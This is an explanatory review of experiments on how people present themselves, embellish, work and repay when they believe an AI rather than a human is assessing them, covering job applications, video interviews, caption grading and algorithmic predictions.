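# How people change their behaviour when they believe an AI is evaluating them

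## How being judged by a machine could change behaviour

Computer systems now score job applicants, grade work and set credit limits based on how borrowers use their phones. Chat assistants also comment on their users' plans and quarrels. Research on human behaviour under AI evaluation studies what people do differently when they know or suspect that such a system is judging them. An AI assessor is a computer system that a person believes is judging them, whether or not it really is, because an applicant who wrongly thinks that software will read a form will still write their answers to suit software.

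Freelancers applying to plan an event described themselves as more analytical, on average, when they expected an AI tool rather than a recruiter to read their answers. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, tested this on the freelancing site Upwork and analysed 278 applications. Applicants rated themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and the average was 4.02 for the recruiter and 4.41 for the AI. Both versions of the question asked applicants to "convince" the assessor, so the invitation to make a good impression was the same and only the assessor differed.

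### Four situations

"Being judged by a machine" can mean several things. The machine may only be present, like an animated face on a second screen that neither records nor assesses the person. It may record what the person does, which somebody could inspect later. It may score the person, with something such as a job, a loan or a payment depending on the score. Or it may tell the person its opinion of them, with no further consequence, as when a chat assistant writes that the user owes a friend an apology.

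Researchers have confused the effects of mere presence with those of feedback. *Can Virtual Observers Affect Our Behavior?*, a review of thirteen experiments with computer-generated onlookers, describes one in which people played a spaceship game with a robot displayed in the cockpit. The experimenters wanted to study mere presence, but the robot also gave feedback by speaking up when the player made a mistake.

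People can easily confuse being recorded with being scored. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, points out that advice from software, unlike a chat with a colleague, leaves a durable, easily audited record of whether the person took it. The record doesn't affect the worker until somebody looks at it, but the worker may behave as though somebody will.

### How the experiments work

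Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change only how the evaluator is labelled. The experimenters give everyone the same task, tell a randomly chosen half that an AI will assess it and the other half that a human will, and compare the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large for chance must come from the label. The Upwork study did not fully meet this standard. Goergen and colleagues invited 1,861 freelancers in alternating batches and only 354 applied, so the mention of an AI could have changed who applied as well as what they wrote. In the team's later experiments, the survey software assigned people to a label after they had joined, which largely removes that worry. Even then, the experiments measure the combined effect of everything people associate with AI, such as coldness, accuracy and speed, and further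 experiments are needed to find out which of these associations affected behaviour.

What the experimenters measure also matters. Asking people how they would approach a task yields self-report. Goergen and colleagues had people rank eight attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide their entry to a research pool. They count this as behaviour because it forced a choice with a consequence, but people were still describing themselves. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) instead measured the quantity and quality of what people produced under each label, which does not rely on self-description.

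To compare findings on different scales, researchers divide the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average. The result is the effect size d:

d = (average under the AI label − average under the human label) / standard deviation

In one of the experiments by Goergen and colleagues, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically they would approach a task, from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 6.00 when the assessor was labelled as an AI and 5.59 when it was labelled as human. With a standard deviation of about 0.93, the gap of 0.41 gives an effect size (d) of 0.44, just below the conventional 0.5 for a medium effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the AI group would outscore a random person from the human group about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect.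 An employer would notice this difference across thousands of applicants, but it is too small to reliably tell which label a particular applicant had seen.

Comparing people who expect an AI assessor with people who expect a human one doesn't show which assessor changed their behaviour, so a third group with no assessor is useful. Goergen and colleagues included one in a later experiment. On the analytical scale, people who simply described themselves averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor 5.60, and those who expected an AI 5.85. Expecting either assessor raised scores, by 0.18 points for the human and 0.43 for the AI. Had the group without an assessor averaged 5.85, the same gap between AI and human would have meant that an AI leaves people's answers unchanged, while a human makes them play down their logic. The baseline is still an imperfect measure of what people are really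 like, because these participants knew that researchers would see their answers.

### What the theories predict

Impression management means adjusting what one shows of oneself in order to be judged well. Leary and Kowalski (1990), in *Impression Management*, split it into motivation and construction. Motivation is how much a person cares what the audience thinks of them. It rises when the audience controls something the person wants, when that thing is worth more, and when the person suspects that their current image falls short. Construction is the choice of what to show. It depends on the audience's values and what the audience already knows, as well as on how people see themselves, who they would like to be and the role they occupy. People often do this honestly, by choosing which true things to show, but it becomes deceptive when they invent or exaggerate.

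To tailor her answer to an AI assessor, an applicant needs some idea of what it rewards. Usually nobody has told her, so she relies on a lay belief, an ordinary person's assumption about how something works. The AI assessment effect is the finding that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI, rather than a human, to assess them. The belief that AI gives more weight to logic than to feeling would explain this effect, even if the belief is false.

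An older experiment with human audiences shows that people respond differently depending on whether they know their audience's views. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment. Some expected to justify those views to another participant. On a 7-point scale where higher means more liberal, people who did not expect to justify their views averaged 4.80. The average was 5.49 among those expecting a liberal partner and 4.37 among those expecting a conservative one. Those who did not know their partner's views averaged 4.68, close to the first group, but they reasoned in more complex ways, apparently trying to meet objections in advance. The pattern appeared only when people wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion. If people respond to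 AI evaluators in the same way, those with a firm idea of what an AI rates highly will shift towards it, while those with no idea will become more careful.

Evaluation apprehension is the worry that someone will judge one badly. It is closer to nerves than to strategy, and it can change behaviour even when nothing material is at stake. The idea arose from a dispute over why people do better at easy tasks and worse at hard ones when others are watching. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1965 that the mere presence of others raises arousal, which favours well-practised responses. In 1968 Nickolas Cottrell and colleagues argued that only onlookers able to evaluate have this effect, and tested the claim by blindfolding some onlookers. On Cottrell's view, a machine should affect behaviour only to the extent that it seems able to judge. A machine that seems able to judge but not to disapprove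 should have a weaker effect than a human.

Social presence is the sense that another social being is there, and a talking face should evoke more of it than an invisible scoring program. Xu et al. (2023) pooled experiments on social robots and found that human-like cues had small effects on social presence and trust overall, but that faces and movement could have medium to large ones. It is less clear whether added presence changes behaviour. Sutskova et al. (2023) found that virtual partners affected people's performance on cognitive tasks whether a computer or a human controlled them. However, *Can Virtual Observers Affect Our Behavior?* covers thirteen experiments and reports an average effect (in g, a measure similar to d) of 0.18 for improvement (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.64) and −0.18 for impairment (−0.40 to 0.04), so the data are compatible with either a small effect or none.

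A machine's lack of feeling may make people feel more judged rather than less. Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025) describes research in which people found a mental health chatbot more judgmental than a human professional. In 41 interviews, participants attributed this to the chatbot's shallow understanding. They felt that a program without human experience could not grasp or validate their feelings.

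In the "computers are social actors" research, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while denying that computers deserve it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists politeness, gender stereotypes and favouritism towards computer "teammates" among the findings. In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them, and displayed praise of its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on that same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same machine gave higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5, with ten people in each group).

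Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people. Both groups averaged 5.7 (d = −0.03). Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new, and that desktop computers are no longer new.

This seriously weakens the claim that the response is automatic and permanent. But Heyselaar concedes that participants today may assume that all computers share data over the internet, and so may have been polite to both. The ratings are consistent with this, since both groups scored about as high as the polite group of 1994, although students in different countries, decades apart, are hard to compare. Heyselaar left out the original experiment's third group, which answered on paper, because paper and screen differ in other ways. Including it might have helped show whether participants were being polite to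 both computers or to neither.

*The User-In-Context Framework* cautions that the classic experiments typically involved single interactions with fixed-rule machines, so they are a poor guide to how people treat systems that remember and adapt. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that people become less polite over the course of an interaction with AI, and that this happens faster than it does between humans.

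Incentive accounts need no feelings about machines at all. A person changes what they do if the change pays. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, give this a mathematical form, which is easiest to see with a single behaviour. Suppose a scoring rule pays an amount β for each unit of a behaviour x, say text messages sent in a week. Moving away from one's usual level x₀ costs (c/2)(x − x₀)², so that large changes cost disproportionately more. The person gains most at

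x = x₀ + β/c

Behaviour stays the same when β is zero and changes when β is positive, and the change is larger when the behaviour is easier to alter (when c is smaller). In a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues paid participants to alter particular phone habits, and also offered them money if an app guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. Outgoing communications were easier to alter than incoming ones, and people altered texts more than calls, which cost more to make. When participants could see how the app made its guess, the performance of standard prediction methods fell by 23% on average.

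When a human is evaluating them, people care about how they look as well as about money. Almog paid 220 people for accuracy in sorting blurred images, with an AI recommendation available in each round. Everyone finished with a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus. Half also knew that the caller would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review had no other consequences, yet AI use was 4.5 percentage points lower in this half, and accuracy was 2.7 points lower. These participants gave up some chance of the bonus to look better to a stranger. The result leaves open whether people would do the same to look good to an AI.

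### Where the predictions conflict

The theories can all be partly right, since an applicant may be nervous, strategic and polite at once. But they make different predictions about how each kind of machine will affect people's behaviour.

| | Present only | Records | Scores, with consequences | States an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression management | Little change | Change if someone who matters may look | Shift towards what people think it rewards | Change if people value its regard |
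| Evaluation apprehension | Change only if it seems able to judge | Change if a judge may see the record | Strain, but less than with a human if it seems unable to disapprove | Depends on whether its disapproval feels real |
| Computers as social actors | As with a human onlooker | As with a human observer | As with a human examiner | As with human praise or blame |
| Incentives | None | None, unless the record can cost or earn something | Shift in whatever pays and is cheap to change | None, unless the opinion is useful information |

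The predictions differ most when an AI's judgement has no consequences for the person being judged. If only incentives matter, people should be indifferent, while on the social-actors view they should react much as they would to a person. Experiments in which an AI comments on people privately, without pay or penalty, bear directly on this disagreement.

When the evaluation has stakes, every theory allows for some change in behaviour, so the direction of the change is better evidence of which theory is right. Nervousness should improve performance on easy tasks and worsen it on hard ones, but it wouldn't explain why people claim to be good at logic. Impression management therefore gains support if experimenters change what people believe the AI values, keep the evaluator's label the same, and find that people describe themselves differently.

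Another test is whether people are as honest with a machine as with a human. If a machine seems unable to disapprove, we would expect people to lie to it more than to a human, and perhaps to confess more too, because both are easier without shame. If people treat machines like people, we would expect them not to lie or confess more to a machine.

Experimenters can also keep the stakes the same and change the machine's face or voice. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024) found that different AI interfaces in recorded job interviews could raise or lower both honest and deceptive impression management. Incentives alone do not easily explain this effect, unless candidates took the interface as a hint about how they would be scored.

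The two explanations also predict different changes over time, which a single session cannot show. If people respond socially to machines because machines are new, the response should fade with use, but if they respond to consequences, it should grow as they learn more each round about what earns a high score.

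## Experiments on how job applicants present themselves to an AI

Job applicants usually have to guess how to get what they want from their assessor. In twelve preregistered studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen and colleagues examined how people in this position describe themselves when they expect an AI rather than a human to judge them.

### How large the effect is

In the Upwork study, freelancers applied to plan a real event. It is the only study that offered an ordinary job, and its result is the least certain. The effect size (d) was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible, medium or in between. Some freelancers may also have seen both advertisements, although the researchers removed the 16 who applied to both.

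The controlled experiments are more convincing. In the college experiment, participants who expected an AI to evaluate them also rated themselves as less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82 on a 7-point scale). People who only wanted to look better in every respect would have had no reason to do this. In four further experiments, with 1,424 people in total, the team varied the setting and sometimes wrote "algorithm" instead of "AI". The effect sizes ranged from 0.22 to 0.72.

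To find out whether some people respond more than others, the team surveyed 1,486 Americans, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Four days later they invited everyone back, and 1,166 took part in the experiment. Those who expected an AI to assess them again described themselves as relying more on thinking than on feeling (d = 0.30). Of about seventeen characteristics the team checked, including knowledge of AI, attitudes to it and the main personality traits, only age clearly altered the effect. The effect was stronger in younger people and undetectable above about age 62.

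The age result may well be a coincidence. If none of the seventeen characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of getting at least one result as strong as this one (p = 0.03). People who knew a lot about AI did not clearly respond differently from people who knew little, and this result is more informative.

In the ranking task that decided entry to a research pool, participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. They expected either a "qualified algorithm" or a "qualified person" to assess the result. Moving an analytical attribute up meant moving another attribute down, whereas on a rating scale people can raise one rating without lowering any other.

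Adding up the ranks of the four analytical attributes gives a score between 10, if all four come first, and 26, if all four come last. An even mix gives 18. Among 1,789 people, the median score was 16 for those who expected the algorithm to evaluate them and 18 for those who expected the person to. The difference equals moving one analytical attribute up two places.

The effect size here is r = 0.11, or a d of about 0.2. This means a random person from the AI group would give a more analytical ranking than a random person from the human group about 56 times in 100. In all the ranking experiments, r for the comparison between AI and human was between 0.06 and 0.15, or a d of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. These effects are smaller than most of those on the rating scales. People may exaggerate less when moving one word up means moving another down, but a ranking of eight words is also a cruder measure.

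Before the task, participants said how much analytical and intuitive ability various positions require, including the one they later applied for. Their answers did not change the effect, which suggests that they were adapting to the assessor rather than to the job.

### The same person under two assessors

To test whether the choice of assessor would change a particular applicant's chances, which comparing two groups can't show, Goergen and colleagues had 1,138 people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. They randomly assigned participants to expect an AI, a human or no assessor in the first session, and either an AI or a human in the second. They mixed the questions about analytical thinking with others, such as questions about communication preferences, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

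In the first session, people who expected an AI assessor shifted more than twice as far from their ordinary self-description as people who expected a human. People who switched between the two assessors averaged 6.00 under the AI and 5.52 under the human, and the order made no detectable difference.

The researchers then imagined an employer who wants people with an analytical score above 6. They calculated that 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did.

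This simulation shows that a modest average shift can matter when many people score close to a cut-off, since half a point is enough to move them over it. It doesn't show that a quarter of real hiring decisions would change. Goergen and colleagues chose the cut-off, although they found similar patterns with others. An employer with ten vacancies would also have to raise the cut-off if everybody's score went up, and the shift would then change who was hired only if some applicants' scores rose more than others'.

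People's answers also vary from day to day. A rough calculation from the published averages and effect sizes, assuming that scores follow bell curves, suggests that about 12% of people would pass only when assessed by the human, even though human assessment lowers the average score. Some of the 27% must also have crossed the threshold because their answers varied rather than because of the assessor. No one measured how well participants would do the job, so the simulation doesn't show whether the employer would end up with worse staff.

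In the same experiment, people who expected an AI to evaluate them gave themselves lower ratings for creativity, risk-taking, concern for ethical and social matters, and effort. If they thought an AI gives most weight to logic, they might well play down their creativity, but it's less obvious why they would claim to work less hard.

### Changing what people think the AI rewards

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a lay belief that AI prioritizes analytical qualities. In the college experiment, participants rated how much their assessor prioritized analytical over intuitive attributes, and the AI group's ratings were 1.6 points higher than the human group's on a 7-point scale. For each extra point on this scale, participants described themselves as 0.18 points more analytical. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.3 points, roughly three quarters of the 0.41-point gap between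 the groups in analytical self-description.

This calculation is consistent with the belief causing the behaviour but can't prove that it does, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random. People who consider themselves analytical may simply be more likely to expect an assessor to value analysis.

The team therefore ran two experiments to try to change the belief. Both used the ranking task and added a third group, which also expected an algorithm to evaluate them. In one, with 2,321 people, the third group first had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. In the other, with 2,370 people, the researchers called it a "misjudgment" to assume that algorithms can't process emotions and intuition, and asked the third group to write down why an algorithm might focus on these as well.

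The table gives the median scores from all the ranking experiments, including a later one about human involvement. Lower scores mean a more analytical self-description. Scores can be compared only within a row because each experiment had different participants.

| What the third group did or expected | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third group | 18 | 16 | – |
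| Questioned their expectations of the AI | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Considered why the AI might focus on intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Expected an AI to screen and a human to decide | 20 | 18 | 19 |

People no longer described themselves as more analytical to an algorithm than to a human when they questioned their expectations. When they considered why an algorithm might focus on intuition, the effect reversed, and they described themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human did (r = 0.06). Impression management predicts this change, but general unease about machines can't explain it, because the assessor was still an algorithm in both cases.

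The writing exercise gives the experiments two weaknesses. The other groups wrote nothing comparable, and spending a few minutes thinking about emotion and intuition might make people feel more intuitive whoever is judging them. The team's pretests give this worry some support, because people's behaviour moved further than their stated beliefs in both cases. Questioning their expectations closed only about half of the gap in belief between the AI and the human, but it closed the whole gap in the rankings in the main experiment. With the stronger prompt, the belief fell to the same level as for a human, while the rankings went past that level.

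The writing exercise also led more people to drop out. In the first experiment, 196 people left the writing group, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups. In the second, 144 left, compared with 31 and 34. Those who stayed may have differed from those who left. A group that wrote about a human assessor would have helped with both problems. The lay belief is still the best available explanation, because it also predicts the direction of the original effect, which the writing exercise can't explain.

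Some employers tell applicants that an AI will screen them but a human will make the final decision. Goergen and colleagues tested this arrangement with 2,330 people, and their self-descriptions fell between those of people expecting only an AI and those of people expecting only a human. This makes sense if applicants are trying to please both. An employer who adds a human decision-maker can therefore expect the effect to weaken but not disappear.

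Other teams do not seem to have published direct replications yet. In the most similar experiment from 2026, Almog and colleagues studied a real work task rather than self-description.

### Whether applicants make things up

Goergen and colleagues could not check whether applicants who emphasised their analytical side were telling the truth. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked applicants directly about making things up. Most of their eight studies concerned one-way video interviews, in which applicants record answers to preset questions without a live interviewer.

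In the first main experiment, 466 people interviewed for a managerial position. They described a time when they had to explain something complex, and said what they would do about a mistake that nobody else had noticed. One group expected a human evaluator, and two expected an AI. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports that the researchers told one of these two groups that the AI would look for facial expressions, verbal sentiment and keywords, and would rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality.

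Afterwards, participants used a 7-point scale to rate statements such as "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials". After adjusting for differences in background, people facing the unexplained AI scored 0.45 points higher than the human group on this kind of deception and 0.45 points lower on honest self-promotion, such as making sure the evaluator knew about their skills. Their stress also rose by 0.48 points more during the interview. When the researchers explained the AI, all three measures were within 0.06 points of the human group's.

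Even with the unexplained AI, the average rating for outright invention was only about 2 on a scale that starts at 1, so most people admitted to little or none. This suggests something milder, at least for outright invention, than Lakhiwal's comment to Melancon that "a lot of embellishment was happening".

The team then repeated the comparison with a real job at stake. They paid people recruited online $3 to write 200 words about green technology, and let them apply for a two-hour job paying $50. Applicants knew that 100 people would get the job. The 398 who applied recorded a video interview and were again randomly assigned to evaluators. Deception was about 0.45 standard deviations higher with the unexplained AI than with a human, and stress rose by about 0.70 standard deviations more. Explaining the AI reduced both deception and the rise in stress to levels that the researchers could not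 distinguish from those with a human.

A fourth group received a similar explanation of how a *human* would evaluate them. This explanation had no detectable effect on deception or stress, and a separate comparison with 259 people gave the same result. Applicants apparently feel they already know what human interviewers want.

Since people may not admit to lying, the team also recruited 398 outside raters for the job-offer experiment. Each rater read one applicant's writing sample, watched the interview, and judged how much the applicant had embellished. The average rating was 3.55 for applicants who faced the unexplained AI, 3.05 for those who faced the explained AI and 2.92 for those who faced a human. These ratings are useful support, but individual judgements are noisy because each applicant had only one rater. The raters also scored the answers for features that tend to accompany true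 accounts, such as specific details and spontaneous corrections. Applicants who admitted to more deception tended to score lower on these features, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.13).

Participants told the researchers that they had to embellish to do well in an unpredictable environment. Lakhiwal compared this to throwing the kitchen sink at the problem. Tetlock and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with a human audience reasoned in more complex ways when they did not know their partner's views. The results may differ because Tetlock's participants expected to defend their opinions to somebody, whereas nobody can ask a follow-up question in a one-way interview.

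In these experiments, explaining the AI to applicants reduced deception, although employers have worried that applicants will game a system if they know how it works. Deception fell even when the team raised the performance bonus from $4 to $12 or used a more detailed explanation. But even the detailed explanation described the criteria only in general terms, and applicants who learn that an AI rates teamwork still don't know which words or expressions will raise their score. When Björkegren and colleagues gave people much more exact information about how an app made its guesses, the guesses became less accurate.

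In *Harvard Business Review*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) advise employers to practise "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates and to check regularly whether applicants are all starting to present themselves in the same way. The findings of Lakhiwal and colleagues support telling applicants what the AI assesses, but they don't show that publishing the exact scoring rule would be safe.

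### What the AI's scores missed

A commercial AI platform also analysed applicants' facial expressions in the first main experiment's interviews and gave each interview an "affinity" score out of 100, which the provider describes as a measure of traits such as politeness, trustworthiness, compassion and cooperation. Applicants facing the unexplained AI, who admitted to the most deception, averaged 61.4, compared with 56.8 for the other two groups.

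The difference is barely statistically significant, and group averages alone don't show that the liars were the ones with high scores. But Lakhiwal and colleagues concluded that the AI's scores failed to distinguish honest from deceptive behaviour. The affinity score also shows how badly the lay belief can mislead applicants, because someone who tried to impress this system by appearing coldly logical would have been emphasising the wrong qualities.

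Human evaluators did better on their own. According to Melancon, they generally penalised applicants who embellished and gave their highest ratings to those who seemed authentic. In the job-offer experiment, raters scored the interview performance of applicants facing the unexplained AI about 0.4 standard deviations lower than that of applicants facing a human, so the applicants facing the AI had apparently harmed their chances, at least with human evaluators.

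The advantage of human judgement shrank when evaluators saw the AI's score. In their second main experiment, Lakhiwal and colleagues had 932 people evaluate the 466 interviews, half of them with the AI's score and half without. Those who saw the score relied heavily on it and discounted their own impressions. A human who makes the final decision may therefore do little to correct an AI that misses deception.

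An AI can miss some deception and still predict applicants' careers better than recruiters do. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared how a widely used commercial tool and professional recruiters evaluated the same 1,019 interviews with real applicants for technology jobs. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of applicants' success in the job market a year later as the recruiters' scores. The team measured success by whether applicants had a job and how senior it was. This was a different tool, and the study did not test whether it could detect lies. Because many employers use AI assessors, success in the job market may also partly reflect a talent for impressing them.

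### Experiments in which applicants lied less

Two smaller studies found the opposite of Lakhiwal and colleagues. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (Suen and Hung, 2025) studied 144 pairs of applicants and interviewers in live or one-way interviews, with or without AI-assisted assessment. In both formats, applicants engaged in less "extensive image creation", the same kind of invention that Lakhiwal and colleagues measured, when an AI assisted.

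In *Is anybody listening?*, Langer, König and Hemsing (2020) conducted a mock interview by voice recording with 124 people, mostly German students. Those who expected automatic evaluation reported less deception than those who expected a human rater. They also gave shorter answers and felt they had fewer opportunities to perform.

Studies of this size can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger, so chance may have played a part. But two studies found results in the same direction, which calls for an explanation. Rivalry between research groups is an unlikely one, since Suen also co-wrote *From Opacity to Transparency*.

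Biased self-reporting is an obvious possible explanation, because people may be more or less willing to admit to lying depending on who judged them. Lakhiwal and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they were about the confidentiality of their answers and found no difference between the groups. Their outside raters saw the same pattern. Suen and Hung collected interviewers' impressions as well as applicants' own reports, but the interviewers generally struggled to detect deception. Biased self-reporting is therefore a more plausible explanation for the results of the two smaller studies than for those of the larger one.

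Cultural differences may also play a part. Lakhiwal and colleagues' participants appear to have been American, Langer and colleagues' were mostly German, and Suen works in Taiwan. If Suen and Hung's applicants were Taiwanese, the same result appeared in two quite different cultures, which makes a simple cultural explanation less plausible. A proper test would use the same interview in several countries.

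Differences in what applicants knew about the AI can explain only part of the conflict. In the experiments by Lakhiwal and colleagues, explaining the AI brought deception back down to the level found with a human evaluator, but not below it. If participants in the two smaller studies had a better idea of what the AI was looking for, that would explain why they weren't more deceptive with the AI than with a human, but something else must have made them less deceptive.

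In an experiment for Orji's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Neuchâtel, *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees' experience*, 160 people did a one-way mock interview for a job at a company concerned with sustainability. Half knew only the evaluator's name, while the others saw a LinkedIn profile with photographs and a post about wind turbines. Those who saw the profile reported more honest ingratiation, meaning sincere attempts to be liked. When participants later watched their recordings and wrote down what they had been thinking, fewer of those who had seen the profile mentioned faking. The evaluator was human in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of an AI, but it suggests that some applicants fake because they don't know whom they are talking to.

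In another experiment, Orji gave 185 people one, three or five minutes for each answer. Neither the time limit nor the time they spent speaking affected how much deception they reported. This gives some reason to doubt that the shorter answers Langer and colleagues observed left people less room to make things up.

Interview design is a more promising explanation. In *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, a field study with real applicants, deception increased or decreased depending on the AI interface, and an interface could also reduce anxiety. Langer and colleagues recorded only voices, while Lakhiwal and colleagues also filmed faces. Applicants may therefore understand "an AI will evaluate you" differently depending on what they see on the screen.

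It may also matter whether the AI assists a human interviewer or replaces one. In Suen and Hung's study, the AI assisted a human, and applicants may have seen it as an additional check on their honesty, whereas in the experiments by Lakhiwal and colleagues it replaced the human. This difference would not explain the result of Langer and colleagues, whose participants also expected automatic evaluation instead of a human rater. Goergen and colleagues compared an AI alone, a human alone and the two together, but they measured only how analytical people claimed to be. Repeating that comparison with a measure of lying would show whether assisting an interviewer and replacing one affect honesty differently.

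## Experiments on work and choices that an AI grades, predicts or learns from

Almog and colleagues tested whether people work as well for an AI grader as for a human one. In November 2024 they paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Each caption had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and participants knew that the grader wanted captions to be interesting, effortful and accurate. Participants were randomly assigned, with 105 expecting ChatGPT to grade their work and 103 expecting a graduate student to do so.

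Participants received $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. The number of bonuses was the same under both graders, so nobody could expect more bonuses from a lenient grader. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, regardless of which grader the writer had expected.

| Average per caption | Expected a human | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
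| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the graduate students (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People wrote more in less time for ChatGPT, and pasted text about twice as often. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, including from chatbots. Pasting also accounts for the time saved, since captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long to write.

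The difference in pasting between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few people did most of the pasting. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and the published figures imply that they produced more than 70% of all the pasted captions. If the ChatGPT group had about ten more of these people than the other group, that alone would explain the difference. Random assignment can produce such an imbalance by chance, though not often.

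### Whether the captions were worse

Almog and colleagues conclude that people did worse work for ChatGPT. Among captions of equal length, those written for ChatGPT scored 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation lower (an effect size, d, of roughly 0.1 to 0.2), depending on the measure of quality.

This conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment for length, because the graduate students' unadjusted grades were slightly *higher* for captions written for ChatGPT. In the team's analysis, 100 extra characters went with about 1 extra point from the graduate students. Captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so they should have scored 0.22 points higher. They scored only 0.10 higher, and the 0.12-point shortfall is the loss of quality. ChatGPT's grades rose by about half a point per 100 characters, so the extra length should have added 0.11 points. Its grades for these captions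 were instead 0.27 points lower, a loss of 0.38.

The choice of grader changed how much people wrote, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can create a difference where none exists. Adjusting for age or education would be harmless, because the choice of grader can't change them.

Suppose that the grader has no effect on quality. Keen workers always write captions worth 6 points and casual workers always write captions worth 5. When a human grades the captions, keen workers write 250 characters and casual workers write 200. When ChatGPT grades them, everyone writes 50 characters more, so keen workers write 300 and casual workers write 250. A researcher who compares only captions of 250 characters will be comparing keen workers in the human group with casual workers in the ChatGPT group, and quality will seem to be a point lower in the ChatGPT group.

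A longer caption may also be better because it can describe more of the picture. An employer who receives the whole caption gets that benefit, but the adjustment for length removes it from the comparison.

The team's tests of the unadjusted grades appear to treat all 4,160 captions as independent, but each person wrote 20 of them, and someone who writes one good caption will probably write others. The 0.10-point difference in the graduate students' grades could therefore easily be due to chance. The best evidence of worse work is the larger drop in ChatGPT's grades, which shows up without adjusting for length, but it comes from only one of the two kinds of grader. A fairer test would require everyone to write captions of the same length.

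The bonuses were the same for both graders, so money is unlikely to explain why people tried less hard for ChatGPT, if they did. Participants also rated how happy a high score from their grader made them, apart from the payment. The average rating was 4.41 out of 5 for a human grader and 4.09 for ChatGPT, so people may have cared more about impressing a human.

Almog and colleagues suggest that people may also have kept their captions short for human graders because they expected humans to prefer concise writing. If so, that expectation was wrong, because the graduate students rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

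Many employers might accept a small loss of quality for cheaper grading. Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while the graduate students cost $6,480.

### Wrong scores that partly come true

The caption writers worked without knowing their grades. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied what people do when they learn how an algorithm has scored them, including when the score is wrong.

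The study used an investment game with two players. The investor has 10 units of money and either keeps all 10 or gives all 10 to the borrower. If the borrower gets the money, it triples to 30 units, and the borrower may return any amount, including nothing. An investor who gets back more than 10 units has gained by trusting the borrower.

All 566 participants played the borrower, and each unit was worth 10 cents. They first answered a questionnaire about themselves. In one condition, they played the game without a prediction. In the other four, they learned that either an algorithm or human experts had used their answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. They also learned whether the investor had seen this prediction before deciding to invest.

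Before learning their prediction, participants chose one repayment for a high prediction and another for a low one. Only the choice that matched their real prediction affected the payments. Bauer and Gill therefore didn't have to lie to anyone to see how people would respond to a wrong score.

| Source of the prediction | Did the investor see it? | Average repayment if the prediction was high | Average repayment if the prediction was low |
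|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Without a prediction, people returned 12.15 units on average. They returned more when they learned that the algorithm had made a high prediction, and less when they learned that it had made a low one.

To test whether wrong scores were responsible, Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to classify people as naturally generous or not. Generous people returned 9.49 units when they learned that the algorithm had predicted a low repayment and that the investor had seen this, compared with 13.73 without a prediction. Less generous people returned 12.46 units after a high prediction, compared with 9.41 without one. Correct predictions made no detectable difference.

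The survey question is only a rough guide to what people are like. When people received no prediction, it correctly identified who would return more than 10 units 63% of the time, so some of the "wrong" predictions may have been right. But the averages for the whole group don't depend on this classification, and they show the same shift.

Bauer and Gill propose two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency for a piece of information to pull later judgements towards it, even when it is irrelevant. A borrower who sees a low prediction may take it as a starting point for what is normal and not adjust far enough from it. If so, the effect should appear even when the investor never sees the prediction, and it did. It was about as large when the predictions came from human experts.

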